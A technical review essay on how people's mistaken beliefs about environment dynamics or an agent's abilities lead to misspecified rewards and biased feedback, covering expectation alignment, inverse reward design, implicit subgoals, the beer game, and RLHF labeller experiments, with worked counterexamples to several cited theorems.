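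Here x^π(s) is the expected number of visits to s under the policy π, discounted so that later visits count for less. The symbol ⋈ stands for <, >, ≤, ≥ or =, and k is a number. In the route example, the human expects x(goal) > 0 and x(fallen) = 0. A policy can meet these limits under one set of dynamics and break them under another.

A reward is human-sufficient if, in the human's own model of the environment, every policy she thinks the agent might choose under that reward meets all her expectations. A human-sufficient reward is misspecified if, under the true dynamics, at least one optimal policy for it fails to meet one of her expectations. A policy is expectation-aligned if it meets all her expectations under the true dynamics.

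The reward of −1 per step is human-sufficient for a human who believes the ledge has a railing, because she expects the agent to take the ledge and thinks it can't fall. The reward is still misspecified, because under the true dynamics an agent that takes the ledge falls one time in five. The long route is expectation-aligned.

An expectation-aligned policy may not be optimal for her full reward. If the true chance of a fall is 0.01, the ledge is worth −5 to her and the long route −10, but her expectation of no falls rules out the ledge, which leaves her 5 worse off. A looser limit on falls would allow the ledge, but the right limit depends on how much reward she must give up to avoid falls, and she is mistaken about that. Mechergui and Sreedharan claim only that numerical limits can represent what people expect, not that people think in such limits.

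### Can one reward work in both models?

Mechergui and Sreedharan's first theorem states that for some pairs of models and some expectation sets, every human-sufficient reward is misspecified. They conclude that it makes no sense to look for a single "true" reward that holds in both models.

Mechergui and Sreedharan's proof uses the supervisor who mixes up two switches. She thinks the left switch leads to the safe end state and the right one to the unsafe state, when the reverse is true. She needs a reward that makes pressing the left switch optimal in her model. They argue that any such reward also makes the agent press the left switch in reality, which takes it to the unsafe state.

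The argument works if the agent can earn rewards only for pressing a switch. The switch with the larger reward is then optimal in both models. But suppose the supervisor gives a reward of 1 for being in the safe state and 0 for everything else. The left switch is then optimal in her model and the right switch is optimal in reality, and the agent reaches the safe state in both cases. This single reward function is human-sufficient and is not misspecified.

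The paper defines reward as a function of state and action, so an end state can carry this reward only if the agent has an action available there, even if that action is just waiting. A footnote allows end states with no actions, but the paper calculates visits to a state by adding up how often the agent takes each action there. If the safe state has no actions, this sum is always 0, and no policy can meet the expectation of visiting it, even in the supervisor's own model. No reward is then human-sufficient, and the example satisfies the theorem only trivially. If the agent can wait in the safe state, a reward for waiting there works in both models. The switches therefore don't support the theorem in the way Mechergui and Sreedharan intend.

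A different example does prove it. A security robot has two settings and guards two doors, A and B, and its owner wants it to watch each door on some nights. She believes the left setting picks a door at random with equal chances and the right setting always picks A. In fact the right setting picks at random and the left setting always picks B. Let l and r be the rewards for choosing the left and right settings, and let a and b be the total discounted rewards from a night at each door. For the owner to get what she expects in her own model, the left setting has to come out ahead:

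l + (a + b)/2 > r + a

In reality, the right setting has to come out ahead:

r + (a + b)/2 > l + b

Adding the two inequalities gives l + r + a + b > l + r + a + b, which is impossible. No reward on states and actions can satisfy both conditions, so the theorem is true.

Some tasks have no suitable reward even when nobody is mistaken about the environment. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states and two actions, where three of the four policies are acceptable. Any reward that makes those three optimal also makes the fourth optimal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the task "always go in the same direction", which has no suitable reward because any mixture of two optimal policies is also optimal.

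Those tasks are harder to express because the reward must make every acceptable policy optimal, while a human-sufficient reward only has to keep unacceptable ones from being optimal. If some fixed policy meets all the human's expectations in her model, she can give 0 for the actions it takes and −1 for all others, a construction that *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* uses in a proof. This reward is human-sufficient as long as she assumes the agent will choose an optimal policy. But it rewards particular actions instead of their results, so it can fail when the actions lead somewhere she didn't expect.

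The supervisor at the switches has the same difficulty. In her model, a reward for pressing the left switch and a reward for reaching the safe state produce identical behaviour. Only the second works in reality, but she has no reason to prefer it. Mechergui and Sreedharan note that people are known to write their idea of a solution into a reward along with the goal, so she may well choose to reward pressing the left switch.

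### Treating the written reward as evidence

An agent can allow for this ambiguity by treating the written reward as evidence about what the human wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent consider which other rewards would have produced the same behaviour in the environment the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer designs a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward gives no useful information about it. The robot should not conclude that she is indifferent to lava, because a penalty for lava would have made no difference where she expected the robot to work.

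Their model assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she would truly value in that environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the resulting behaviour)

A larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the one she wrote. The robot plans cautiously by choosing a path that does well even under the worst of a sample of likely rewards.

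Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The designer's environment was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test environment was 5% lava. Robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even when the designer had given them no way of labelling lava. Both kinds did worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, which misled the literal robots. Robots using inverse reward design had to work from the sorted terrain, which made it harder to infer the likely rewards and how uncertain they were. A robot that plans cautiously by avoiding whatever the designer didn't foresee will also avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold.

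The method assumes that the designer has a particular environment in mind, which can be the one she falsely believes in. If she believes the ledge has a railing, no policy leads to a fall in that environment, so the written reward carries no information about how bad a fall would be. If the agent considers penalties from 0 to 100, the ledge's worst-case value is −24 when p is 0.20, and the agent takes the long route. When p is 0.01, the worst-case value is −5, and it takes the ledge. If it also considers a penalty of 1,000, that value drops to −14, and it takes the long route again. The agent's choice therefore depends on which penalties it thinks possible before it sees the written reward.

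Mechergui and Sreedharan say that their theorem rules out inverse reward design, because the method looks for one reward that applies in both environments. This is true for the two doors, where no such reward exists. At the switches, the method leaves the agent undecided. Suppose it considers only two rewards, one that gives 1 for pressing the left switch and one that gives 1 for reaching the safe state. In the real environment, each switch earns 1 under one of these rewards and 0 under the other, so both switches have the same worst case. The agent needs more information, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who proposed the method, expect follow-up questions to the designer to be important.

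### Asking which states matter

The algorithm in *Expectation Alignment* chooses such questions. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that the agent knows T_H, that the human expects the agent to choose an optimal policy, and that each of her expectations concerns either states the agent must visit or states it must never visit.

The agent first solves the human's model with the reward she wrote. Because that reward is human-sufficient, every policy that is optimal in that model meets her expectations, so all these policies visit the states she wants visited and none visits the states she wants avoided. The agent can therefore list the states that all of them visit as candidate goal states and the states that none of them visits as candidate forbidden states. These lists contain everything she cares about and probably much that she doesn't.

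The agent builds the lists using linear programs, which maximise a sum subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are the visit frequencies x(s, a). One set of constraints makes the frequencies consistent with the dynamics, and another requires the total reward to equal the best possible in her model. For each state, the agent checks whether any solution visits it and whether any avoids it.

The agent then looks for a policy that visits all the candidate goals and avoids all the candidate forbidden states under the true dynamics. If it finds one, it can act without asking the human. Otherwise, another linear program finds the policy that breaks the candidate requirements by the smallest total amount, and the agent asks the human about a state where that policy breaks a requirement. If she confirms that the state matters, the requirement becomes binding. If not, the agent drops it. The agent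 repeats this until it finds an acceptable policy, learns that none exists, or runs out of states to ask about.

The program as printed requires the number of visits to each goal state to be at least 0. Every policy satisfies this constraint, so it never forces the agent to visit a goal or to ask about missing one. Requiring a small positive number of visits would fix this error.

With that correction, the algorithm can protect the human who believes in the railing, but it has to ask her 13 questions in an example with 15 states. In her model, the only optimal policy is to take the ledge, so the candidate forbidden states are the fall and all nine stops on the long route. The agent first asks whether it must avoid falling, and she says yes. Only the long route is left, but before taking it, the agent has to ask about each of its nine stops and about the three stops on the ledge that it will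 now miss. The algorithm needs fewer questions when her model has many optimal policies, because fewer states are then visited by all of them or by none.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid, with four sizes of each kind and five random versions of each size. The human's model was wrong about one feature, such as where the obstacles were or whether there was a moving walkway. The expectations were to reach a goal and avoid some randomly chosen states. The table gives the averages for the largest grid of each kind.

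| Domain | Grid | Questions asked | Time (seconds) | Expectations broken by modified inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four Rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

The number of questions is small compared with the number of states, which is 121 in the Walkway grid. Minimax-regret querying, an older method of asking about side effects, solved none of the problems within 30 minutes.

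The comparison with inverse reward design is weaker than it looks because Mechergui and Sreedharan left out the inference over possible rewards, which takes too long to compute. Their version gives a positive reward to every candidate goal and a negative one to every candidate forbidden state, then plans as if that reward were certain. The original method plans cautiously because it tracks uncertainty about the reward. The experiment shows that acting on unchecked guesses violates expectations, but it doesn't measure how often the original method would do so.

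The new algorithm's agent also had the human's exact model, and the program answered its questions by looking up the true expectations. The agent might not have these advantages in practice, and the guarantee that it never breaks an expectation depends on both. If the agent is wrong about T_H, a state that matters may be missing from both lists, and then the agent will never ask about it.

### States the human thinks unavoidable

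Tulli and colleagues' agent looks for one kind of unstated goal. It needs only a set of possible human models, which may be infinite, and doesn't have to know T_H.

A state is a bottleneck if every path from the start to the goal passes through it. The river and the city centre are bottlenecks in the tourist's model but not in the agent's, because the metro avoids them. An implicit subgoal is a bottleneck in the human's model that she also wants the agent to visit. She has no reason to mention it, because she thinks the agent can't reach the goal without it.

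Bottlenecks depend only on which moves are possible, not on how likely each outcome is. Tulli and colleagues can therefore replace every uncertain action with a set of deterministic actions, one for each possible outcome, without changing the bottlenecks. With finitely many states, this leaves a finite number of models to check, even if the original set was infinite. Because bottlenecks don't depend on probabilities, the method addresses only mistakes about what is possible. A human who thinks the chance of a fall is 0.20 instead of 0.01 has the same bottlenecks as the agent. The method also doesn't look for states to avoid, so an agent using it would not ask the human who believes in the railing about falls.

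To test whether a state is a bottleneck, the agent plans with a hypothetical penalty for entering it that is larger than the reward for reaching the goal. If some plan still has a positive value, that plan reaches the goal without entering the state, so the state isn't a bottleneck. The agent collects the bottlenecks from all possible human models and checks which of them it can visit together on the way to the goal. If it can visit them all, it does so without asking the human anything.

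Otherwise it has to choose a question. The expected cost of asking about a state s is

cost of asking + P(wanted) × cost after "yes" + P(not wanted) × cost after "no"

The later costs include any further questions. They are zero once the agent either can visit everything the human might still want or knows that it can't visit all of what she has confirmed. Tulli and colleagues treat choosing the questions as an MDP whose states are the answers so far. They also state a theorem that simplifies the problem, which is that it is always optimal to ask first, in any order, about the bottlenecks that the agent can't visit at all.

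The theorem isn't true in general. Suppose the candidates are a closed bridge, which the tourist wants to cross with probability 0.01, and two squares, each of which she wants to see with probability 0.99. The agent can visit either square but not both. If it asks about the bridge first, it will need about 2.97 questions on average. If it asks about the squares first, it will need about 2.01, because it will usually learn after two questions that it can't satisfy her. The proof assumes that the agent must eventually ask about the bridge, but here it usually doesn't have to. If all three places are equally likely to matter, asking about the bridge first is best.

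Tulli and colleagues compared their method with asking about every bottleneck, again with simulated answers. In a maze with 64 states, their method needed 3.2 questions on average, while asking about every bottleneck took 11.6. Results were similar in two other domains of that size, but in the Four Rooms domain both methods needed 3.2. The difference was smaller in mazes with 16 states, where the averages were 2.6 and 3.9.

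They also ran a study with 54 people recruited online. Each participant saw two robots, one that asked about every possible location or action and one that asked a single targeted question, then watched a video of each robot doing the task. In the tour-guide scenario, 28 participants wanted to reach a museum by way of the port and were supposed to believe that a ferry made this route necessary. In the office scenario, 26 participants wanted coffee and were supposed to expect dark roast because they thought the robot couldn't reach the light roast.

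When asked which robot they would buy, 68.5% of participants chose the one that asked the targeted question (p = 0.009). The share was 71.4% in the tour scenario (p = 0.03) and 65.4% in the office scenario, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). The exhaustive robot asked 22 questions in the tour scenario and 5 in the office scenario.

This preference suggests that people dislike answering many questions when one seems to be enough. It doesn't show that the algorithm finds the right question, because the study had no robot that asked a single question chosen in some other way. The study also had no robot that asked nothing, so it can't show whether people think a targeted question is worth the interruption. The researchers supplied the mistaken beliefs through the scenarios, so the study provides little evidence of how often people leave goals unstated for this reason in ordinary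 life.

Participants' answers matched the best way of doing the task only 68.1% of the time, and on a few questions more than 85% of participants chose a response that didn't match. Tulli and colleagues take this to confirm that people's assumptions differ from what the robot should do. But their algorithm relies on correct answers, and a mistaken belief can affect an answer as easily as an instruction. If the robot asks the tourist whether it needs to go by the port, she may say yes only because she thinks the ferry is the only way across. The robot could separate what she wants from what she thinks is necessary by asking whether she would still want to pass the port if there were another way to the museum.

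## Experiments on how beliefs about dynamics shape what people choose and approve

The ledge, the railing and the tourist's metro are invented cases. They matter in practice only if real people misjudge dynamics systematically and if their choices and approval follow their beliefs rather than the true dynamics. Experiments on inventory management and simple reasoning tasks show that people make systematic mistakes. Two recent experiments changed people's beliefs and measured the effect on their feedback.

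### Beer that is already on its way

The Beer Distribution Game is a classroom simulation of a beer supply chain from MIT. Sterman (1987) used it as an experiment in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, and *Management Science* published a version in 1989. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, players fill incoming orders and order more beer from the next player up the chain, except the factory, which brews its own. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and a case that a player owes but can't deliver costs $1. Orders take at least four weeks to arrive, or three weeks at the factory. Players may not talk to each other, and the team with the lowest total cost wins a small pot of money.

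Customers buy four cases a week at first and eight cases a week from week 5 on. Nothing else disturbs the system, and only the retailer sees the change directly.

Sterman analysed 11 games with 44 players, a mix of students and executives, and dropped 37 other games, mostly because the players had made bookkeeping errors. The average team's costs were $2,028. The optimal policy was too hard to calculate, so Sterman used a computer to search for the best settings of a simple ordering rule that relied on the same information the teams had. That rule would have cost $204, about a tenth of what the teams spent, and the true optimum may be lower still. The dropped games tended to have slightly worse results, so the real gap is probably a little larger. MIT News reported a similar average, around $2,000, in 2012.

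The players' orders swung up and down although demand was almost constant, and the swings grew along the chain. Factory orders peaked at 32 cases a week on average, four times what customers were buying. To find out why, Sterman fitted a rule to each player's orders:

order = expected demand + c × (target − stock − m × beer on order)

Here c is the share of a shortfall that the player tries to correct each week, and m is the share of the beer already on order that she takes into account. The best value for both is 1. The average m was 0.34, and only five players had an m above two-thirds.

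Suppose a player is 10 cases short, tries to correct the whole shortfall every week and waits four weeks for a delivery. With m = 1, she orders 10 extra cases once and then waits. With m = 0, she orders 10 extra cases in each of the four weeks, for a total of 40 before the first ones arrive. With the average m of 0.34, she orders about 24. When the surplus arrives, she stops ordering, and the next player up the chain sees demand collapse.

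A low m doesn't prove that the players had false beliefs about the delays. The game leader had explained the system and the board showed each delay, so a player could have understood the delays and still failed to work out what to order because of limited planning. Sterman offers evidence that beliefs were also at fault. A player who expects to sell four cases a week and waits four weeks for deliveries needs 16 cases on order, but a regression across players suggests that they aimed for only 8.4. That estimate is rough, because the regression explains just 9% of the variation.

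The players' own accounts are more informative. After the game, Sterman asked them to sketch customer demand. Most drew a wave that peaked at between 12 and 40 cases and then fell to between 0 and 12. They blamed the customers for swings that the team's own orders had caused. In MDP terms, they were wrong about the transition function, because they thought the orders reaching them didn't depend on their own actions. But they drew the sketches after playing, so the sketches may partly be excuses for a bad result rather than the beliefs that guided their orders.

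The players also could not predict demand, and some overordering may have been a sensible response to that. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told everyone the distribution of demand, and the swings in orders still grew along the chain. In *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, Croson, Donohue and colleagues (2012) fixed demand at four cases a week, announced this publicly and started the game in balance, so that every player could minimise costs by passing on the order she had just received. Orders still swung, and the vast majority of players still gave too little weight to the beer already on its way.

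Croson and colleagues suspected that players ordered extra because they didn't trust their teammates to play well. When computers following the optimal rule played the other three positions, the human players' orders became much steadier. So part of the original problem came from players' beliefs about their teammates, which were often accurate. But even with reliable partners, most players still gave too little weight to beer they had ordered but not yet received, so distrust can't explain the whole problem. Practice may help more than these results suggest, since Fu and Gonzalez found that performance improved significantly when people played the game repeatedly.

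### People in a department store

A much simpler task has no teammates, costs or delays. Participants see a graph of how many people enter and leave a department store each minute over half an hour. More than 90% can read off when the most people entered or left. Fewer than half can say when the most people were in the store, which is when departures overtake arrivals for good. The task involves only one quantity that rises with arrivals and falls with departures, but people with technical degrees also get it wrong.

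In *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2009) conclude from a series of experiments that trouble with graphs, unfamiliar settings and lack of motivation don't account for people's errors about accumulation. *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?* repeated the task with 400 participants and found the same failure, though answering an analytical question beforehand helped slightly. By contrast, *Stock-flow failure can be explained by task format* argues that the way researchers present the task may hide what people understand.

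In both tasks, people misjudge dynamics in a common direction. A learner cannot remove an error that most people share by averaging over many answers, though averaging would bring it close to the truth if the errors were random.

### Changing the ground but not the goal

In the beer game, players' beliefs are hard to separate from their skill at planning. Shaheen and colleagues avoided this problem by changing beliefs directly. Their 211 participants planned paths for an elf trying to reach a cookie without falling into a hole. Each of the 20 maps was a grid of 6 by 12 tiles with 12 to 25 holes, and the best path depended on whether the ground was stable or slippery.

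The researchers randomly assigned each participant a map style that suggested either dry grass or ice. As a baseline, participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on two plans, one along the cliff edges and one away from them, and then drew their own path. The researchers then gave each participant one of two texts at random, telling them either to relax because the ground was stable and cliff edges were "completely safe", or to be careful because the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Neither text changed the goal. Participants then rated again, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely Elfie was to slip along an edge.

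After that they gave feedback in three games of five rounds each, in random order:

- In the comparison game, they chose between two paths for the same map, one based on the solution for stable ground and one on the solution for slippery ground.
- In the correction game, they dragged points on a path that Elfie had already planned.
- In the intervention game, they placed up to five obstacles. Elfie kept the path up to the obstacle and replanned from there.

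Elfie never carried out a plan, so participants couldn't learn about the ground by watching.

The researchers scored the feedback by measuring how far each participant's path was from the paths for stable ground and slippery ground. They used dynamic time warping, which lines up two paths of different lengths before measuring the distance between them. A higher score means the path was closer to the cautious solution. They standardised the scores, so an effect of 1 is one standard deviation.

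A mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Shaheen and colleagues expected the text to change how risky the ground seemed, and the perceived risk to change the feedback. They estimated how much the text changed the risk ratings (a) and how much the feedback differed between participants who had read the same text but gave different ratings (b). The product a × b is the indirect effect, the part of the text's influence that passes through perceived risk. The direct effect is the difference in feedback between participants who had read different texts but gave the same rating.

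| Effect of the "stable" text compared with the "slippery" text | Grass maps | Ice maps |
|---|---|---|
| On perceived risk (a) | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Of perceived risk on caution in feedback (b) | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect (a × b) | −0.593 | −0.327 |
| 95% interval for the indirect effect | −0.920 to −0.292 | −0.547 to −0.149 |
| Direct effect | −0.475 | −0.662 |

The negative signs mean that people who read that the ground was stable saw less risk and gave less cautious feedback. Neither interval for the indirect effect includes zero. The indirect and direct effects add up to a shift of about one standard deviation on both kinds of map (−1.07 on grass and −0.99 on ice). Perceived risk accounts for a little over half of the shift on grass and about a third on ice.

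### How much the trial establishes

The researchers randomly assigned the texts, so the claim that the text changed the feedback is secure. The claim that it did so by changing perceived risk is weaker, because they measured perceived risk but didn't assign it, so b is a correlation. A timid participant may both rate a slip as more likely and draw wider paths, regardless of how she interprets the text. The researchers can use the baseline ratings and paths to adjust for some of these differences, but not all.

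The direct effects are large and have several possible explanations. Shaheen and colleagues wrote the texts as descriptions of the ground so that participants wouldn't just do as they were told, but one text opens with "Relax" and the other with "BE CAREFUL!", which are both instructions. Some participants may have obeyed them without forming any view about the tiles. Others may have started to care more about falls, in which case the text changed their reward. A single rating on a five-point scale may also be a crude measure of belief. If participants' beliefs changed in ways the scale missed, the analysis would count part of the indirect effect as direct.

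Shaheen and colleagues also conclude that the result holds for all three kinds of feedback and both kinds of map. They found no significant differences between the kinds of feedback, but this doesn't show that they are the same. For the maps, the estimated difference between the two indirect effects is −0.267, with an interval from −0.641 to 0.102, which is consistent with no difference and with a difference larger than either effect. The evidence suggests that switching from comparisons to corrections would not get rid of the problem, since the text shifted the feedback in every game.

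Almost all the participants (97%) had ties to Arizona State University, and their average age was 20. This matters more for estimating the size of the effect than for judging whether beliefs affect feedback at all. The contrast between the texts was also about as stark as possible, so the trial can't show how much feedback would shift under a subtler misconception, such as believing the chance of a fall is 0.08 when it is really 0.04.

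The trial also had no true dynamics, because Elfie never moved. Neither text was false, so a participant who chose the long way round on slippery ground was giving sensible feedback. Whereas the beer game and department store experiments show people getting dynamics wrong, this trial shows that people's feedback follows the dynamics they have in mind.

Finally, no agent learned from the feedback, so the trial did not measure value loss. A shift of one standard deviation in feedback could lead to a large loss or to none. Approval of the long route may or may not reduce value, depending on the true chance of a fall. A learner might also correct for the belief, and Reddy and colleagues have an algorithm that estimates T_H for this purpose. Shaheen and colleagues add that letting people watch the agent might not correct their mistake, because a cautious person may never let the agent try the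 risky path.

### When the doubt is about the agent

A person may know exactly how the environment works and still want the agent to avoid a risky route, because she doubts the agent can follow it safely. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) study such beliefs about the agent's abilities in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called labellers compare examples of behaviour, and a program learns a policy from their answers. In the paper's opening case, a car can drive straight to its destination along a cliff edge or take a longer road away from the cliff. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly, but a labeller who approves it may be teaching a car that will imitate the drive imperfectly and go over the edge.

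The ledge works the same way. Suppose the ground itself makes the agent fall with probability 0.01, but the agent also has a 10% chance of a misstep at the dangerous point, where any misstep causes a fall. The total chance of a fall is then about 0.11, which makes the short route worth about −14.9. A misstep on the long route does no harm, so that route is still worth −10 and is now the better choice. The short route is better only if the agent missteps less than about 5% of the time.

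Dandekar and colleagues build this into a model of how people compare two stretches of behaviour. Knox and colleagues had proposed that people judge actions by their regret, which assumes that the agent will behave optimally afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues replace optimal behaviour with π_belief, the policy that the labeller expects the agent to follow. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what π_belief would do on average in the same state, provided that the agent follows π_belief from then on. If A₁ and A₂ are the discounted sums of the advantages along the two stretches, then

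P(she prefers the first) = exp(βA₁) / (exp(βA₁) + exp(βA₂))

A larger β again means her choices follow her judgement more closely. If she thinks the agent is clumsy, she judges stepping onto the ledge to have a low advantage, even when the example she is shown ends well.

A theorem in the paper bounds the loss from a wrong belief relative to an ideal belief, which is any belief that leads a labeller to give the answers that produce the best trained policy. If her estimate of one action's value differs by δ from the estimate she would make under an ideal belief, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ). The theorem assumes that her answers contain no noise and that the trained policy is consistent with all of them.

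The definition is too loose for the theorem to hold as stated. Suppose a safe action is worth 0, while a risky one leads to a second choice between winning 1 and losing 1. Every labeller tells the agent to win at the second choice, so the trained agent will win there, and with γ = 0.9 the risky action is worth 0.9. A labeller who expects the agent to lose 49% of the time values the risky action at 0.018 and approves it. Her belief counts as ideal because it leads to the best policy. Another labeller, who expects it to lose 51% of the time, values the risky action at −0.018 and rejects it. Their estimates differ by 0.036, so the theorem limits the loss to 0.36, but the actual loss is 0.9. The proof works if the ideal belief is instead defined as the true values under the best trained policy. The second labeller's error is then 0.918, which puts the limit far above the actual loss.

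### What a wrong view of the agent costs

Unlike Shaheen and colleagues, Dandekar and colleagues trained agents on the feedback, although the feedback came from a program. They used a 7-by-7 grid with a reward of 200 at the goal, −200 at each of two cliff cells and −1 everywhere else. The agent moves at random a certain share of the time and otherwise follows its policy. The simulated labeller may misjudge that share. The table gives the average return after training.

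| Random moves the labeller expects | Agent makes 0% | Agent makes 10% | Agent makes 30% | Agent makes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

An accurate labeller gives the best result for three of the four agents. The exception is the agent that makes 10% random moves, which does better when the labeller thinks it makes none. Dandekar and colleagues stress the danger of overrating an agent, which then learns to walk close to the cliffs and often falls. In their figures, however, underrating an agent can do more harm. Assuming the agent makes no random moves loses 0.37 when it makes 30% and 1.09 when it makes 50%, while expecting 30% from an agent that makes none loses 6.21. The results come from a single small grid and are uneven. A labeller who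 expects 10% random moves does worse with the two agents that make the most random moves than one who expects none.

An agent that sometimes moves at random behaves like a steady agent in an environment that sometimes pushes it off course. The labeller's mistake in this simulation is therefore also a mistake about dynamics, if the random moves count as part of the environment. Beliefs about the agent differ from beliefs about dynamics when the agent's failures are bad choices that training could correct.

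### Labellers who saw a crash

Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether real labellers' views of an agent affect their preferences. They randomly assigned participants recruited online to three groups. One group watched a video of a simulated car that obeyed traffic laws and overtook a slower car without trouble. Another watched the car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. A control group saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving that left less room for error, such as overtaking a slow car, and the other showed more patient driving on the same road.

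Participants who had seen the crash preferred the patient driving more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect size (Cliff's delta) was 0.31, so if we picked one participant at random from each group, the one who saw the crash would have the stronger preference about two times in three. The control group fell in between and didn't differ significantly from either group.

This evidence is weaker than that from the trial with Elfie. Of the 259 people who took part, only 146 passed the checks on attention and data quality, and the final analysis used 46 from each group. To pass the attention checks, participants had to strongly prefer good driving in two obvious comparisons and report extreme confidence. The analysis then used only the answers about which they were extremely confident. Because participants saw the videos before the researchers applied these filters,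 the videos may have affected which participants and answers were kept. Seeing a crash can also make people more afraid of accidents in general without changing what they think of this car. However, when a language model rated participants' written comments, the ratings indicated a lower opinion of the car among those who had seen the crash, which supports the explanation based on beliefs.

A labeller who sends Elfie the long way round may think that the ground is slippery or that Elfie is clumsy, and her feedback looks the same in both cases. If she is wrong about the ground, it is best to tell her the truth about it. If she is wrong about the agent, the best belief to give her is how well it will perform after training, but nobody knows that yet, and it depends partly on her own answers. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling labellers about an agent's known limits and showing them its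 latest behaviour between rounds of training. That should help with limits that won't change, such as a car's wide turning circle. But a labeller who watches an unsteady early version may rule out the ledge, and if the agent later becomes steady, her old answers can keep it on the long route, where it does 5 worse than it could.

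## Inferring goals from a person with mistaken beliefs about dynamics

An agent that infers what a person wants from her choices needs to know roughly what she expects those choices to lead to. Reward learning methods usually assume that she knows the true dynamics. If she doesn't, the agent will treat choices caused by her false beliefs as evidence of what she values.

Suppose the agent knows that the chance of a fall on the ledge is 0.01 and assumes the human knows it too, but doesn't know the penalty F she assigns to a fall. The short route is worth −4 − 0.01F and the long route −10. When she chooses the long route, the agent infers that F is more than 600. In fact F is 100, and she chose the long route because she believes the chance of a fall is 0.20.

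On these two routes, the agent copies her choice and loses the same 5 that she would. But it also applies the inferred penalty in places where she has never made a choice. Suppose a new route saves 10 steps and has a fall chance of 0.02. Taking it gains her 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 8. With a penalty above 600, the agent calculates an expected loss of more than 12 from falling, so it doesn't take the route.

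If she instead underestimates the chance of falling, the agent takes too much risk. Suppose the true chance is 0.20 and she believes it is 0.01. She takes the ledge, and the agent infers that F is less than 30. It then accepts a shortcut that saves 10 steps at a fall chance of 0.20. It expects the shortcut to leave her better off by at least 4, but on average she ends up worse off by 10.

### Why more choices don't help

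If the human believes the chance of a fall is q and sets the penalty for a fall at F steps, she takes a ledge whenever it saves more than qF steps. With q = 0.20 and F = 100, that threshold is 20 steps. An agent that sees enough of her choices at ledges of different lengths can find the threshold exactly, but it can't determine q and F separately. Someone who believes the chance is 0.01 and sets the penalty at 2,000 would make all the same choices. Since the agent assumes she believes 0.01, it settles on a precise estimate of 2,000 for the penalty, which is 20 times too high.

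Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved a more general result. As Gong describes it, nobody can infer both a person's reward and how she turns it into actions without assuming something about one of them. For instance, a person who always picks the best action for some reward behaves exactly like one who always picks the worst action for the negative of that reward. Gong replies that the result applies only when the person's reasoning process is unknown, because any reward can fit any behaviour if the agent is free to choose the process. An agent that assumes she plans well given her beliefs can't do this. But the ledges show that some ambiguity remains even when she plans perfectly. Gong accepts this and adds that having to learn her beliefs about the dynamics as well as her reward makes the ambiguity worse.

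The agent can separate q from F if it sees a choice that depends on only one of them. If she would accept a detour of up to 100 steps to avoid a certain fall, then F is 100, and the threshold of 20 steps gives q = 0.20.

A similar confusion arises when the agent is wrong about what the person could do. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, imagine someone who steers a robot arm with a joystick and can't avoid spilling some coffee. If the robot thinks she could have kept the cup upright, it concludes that she wants to spill. They prove that a robot that overestimates her options can become certain of the wrong reward, even if she is perfectly rational. A robot that underestimates her options may learn nothing, but it won't become certain of the wrong reward.

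The argument about skill also applies to options a person has never heard of. The human who had never heard of the tunnel took the ledge and lost 2. If an agent counts the tunnel among her options, it concludes that she would accept a loss of at least 2 to avoid tunnels. An agent that leaves the tunnel out correctly draws no conclusion about her preferences regarding tunnels.

### How the error in the reward grows

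No agent will have a perfect model of a person, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan study this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Their learner has a model of how likely a person with any given reward is to take each action, and it picks the reward that makes her observed actions most likely. They measure the model's error by its KL divergence from the person's real policy, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

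In the worst case, a tiny error in the model of the human causes a large error in the inferred reward. When actions are continuous, any set of observed actions has a human policy that is arbitrarily close to the assumed one but for which the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. This policy is the assumed one with narrow spikes of probability added at the observed actions under one reward, chosen to be far from the reward the learner will infer. The spikes are too narrow to change the policy much, but they make the observed actions the person's most likely ones under that reward. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the spikes have to fall on exactly the actions the learner observed.

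They also prove a reassuring result for the average case:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the policies

The constant c says how sharply a person's choices distinguish one reward from another. Formally, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards by at least c as the reward changes. For mistaken dynamics, they show that the average divergence is at most

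2 × (number of actions) × R_max × Δ / (1 − γ)²

Here Δ is the largest total difference between the probabilities she believes and those the learner thinks she believes.

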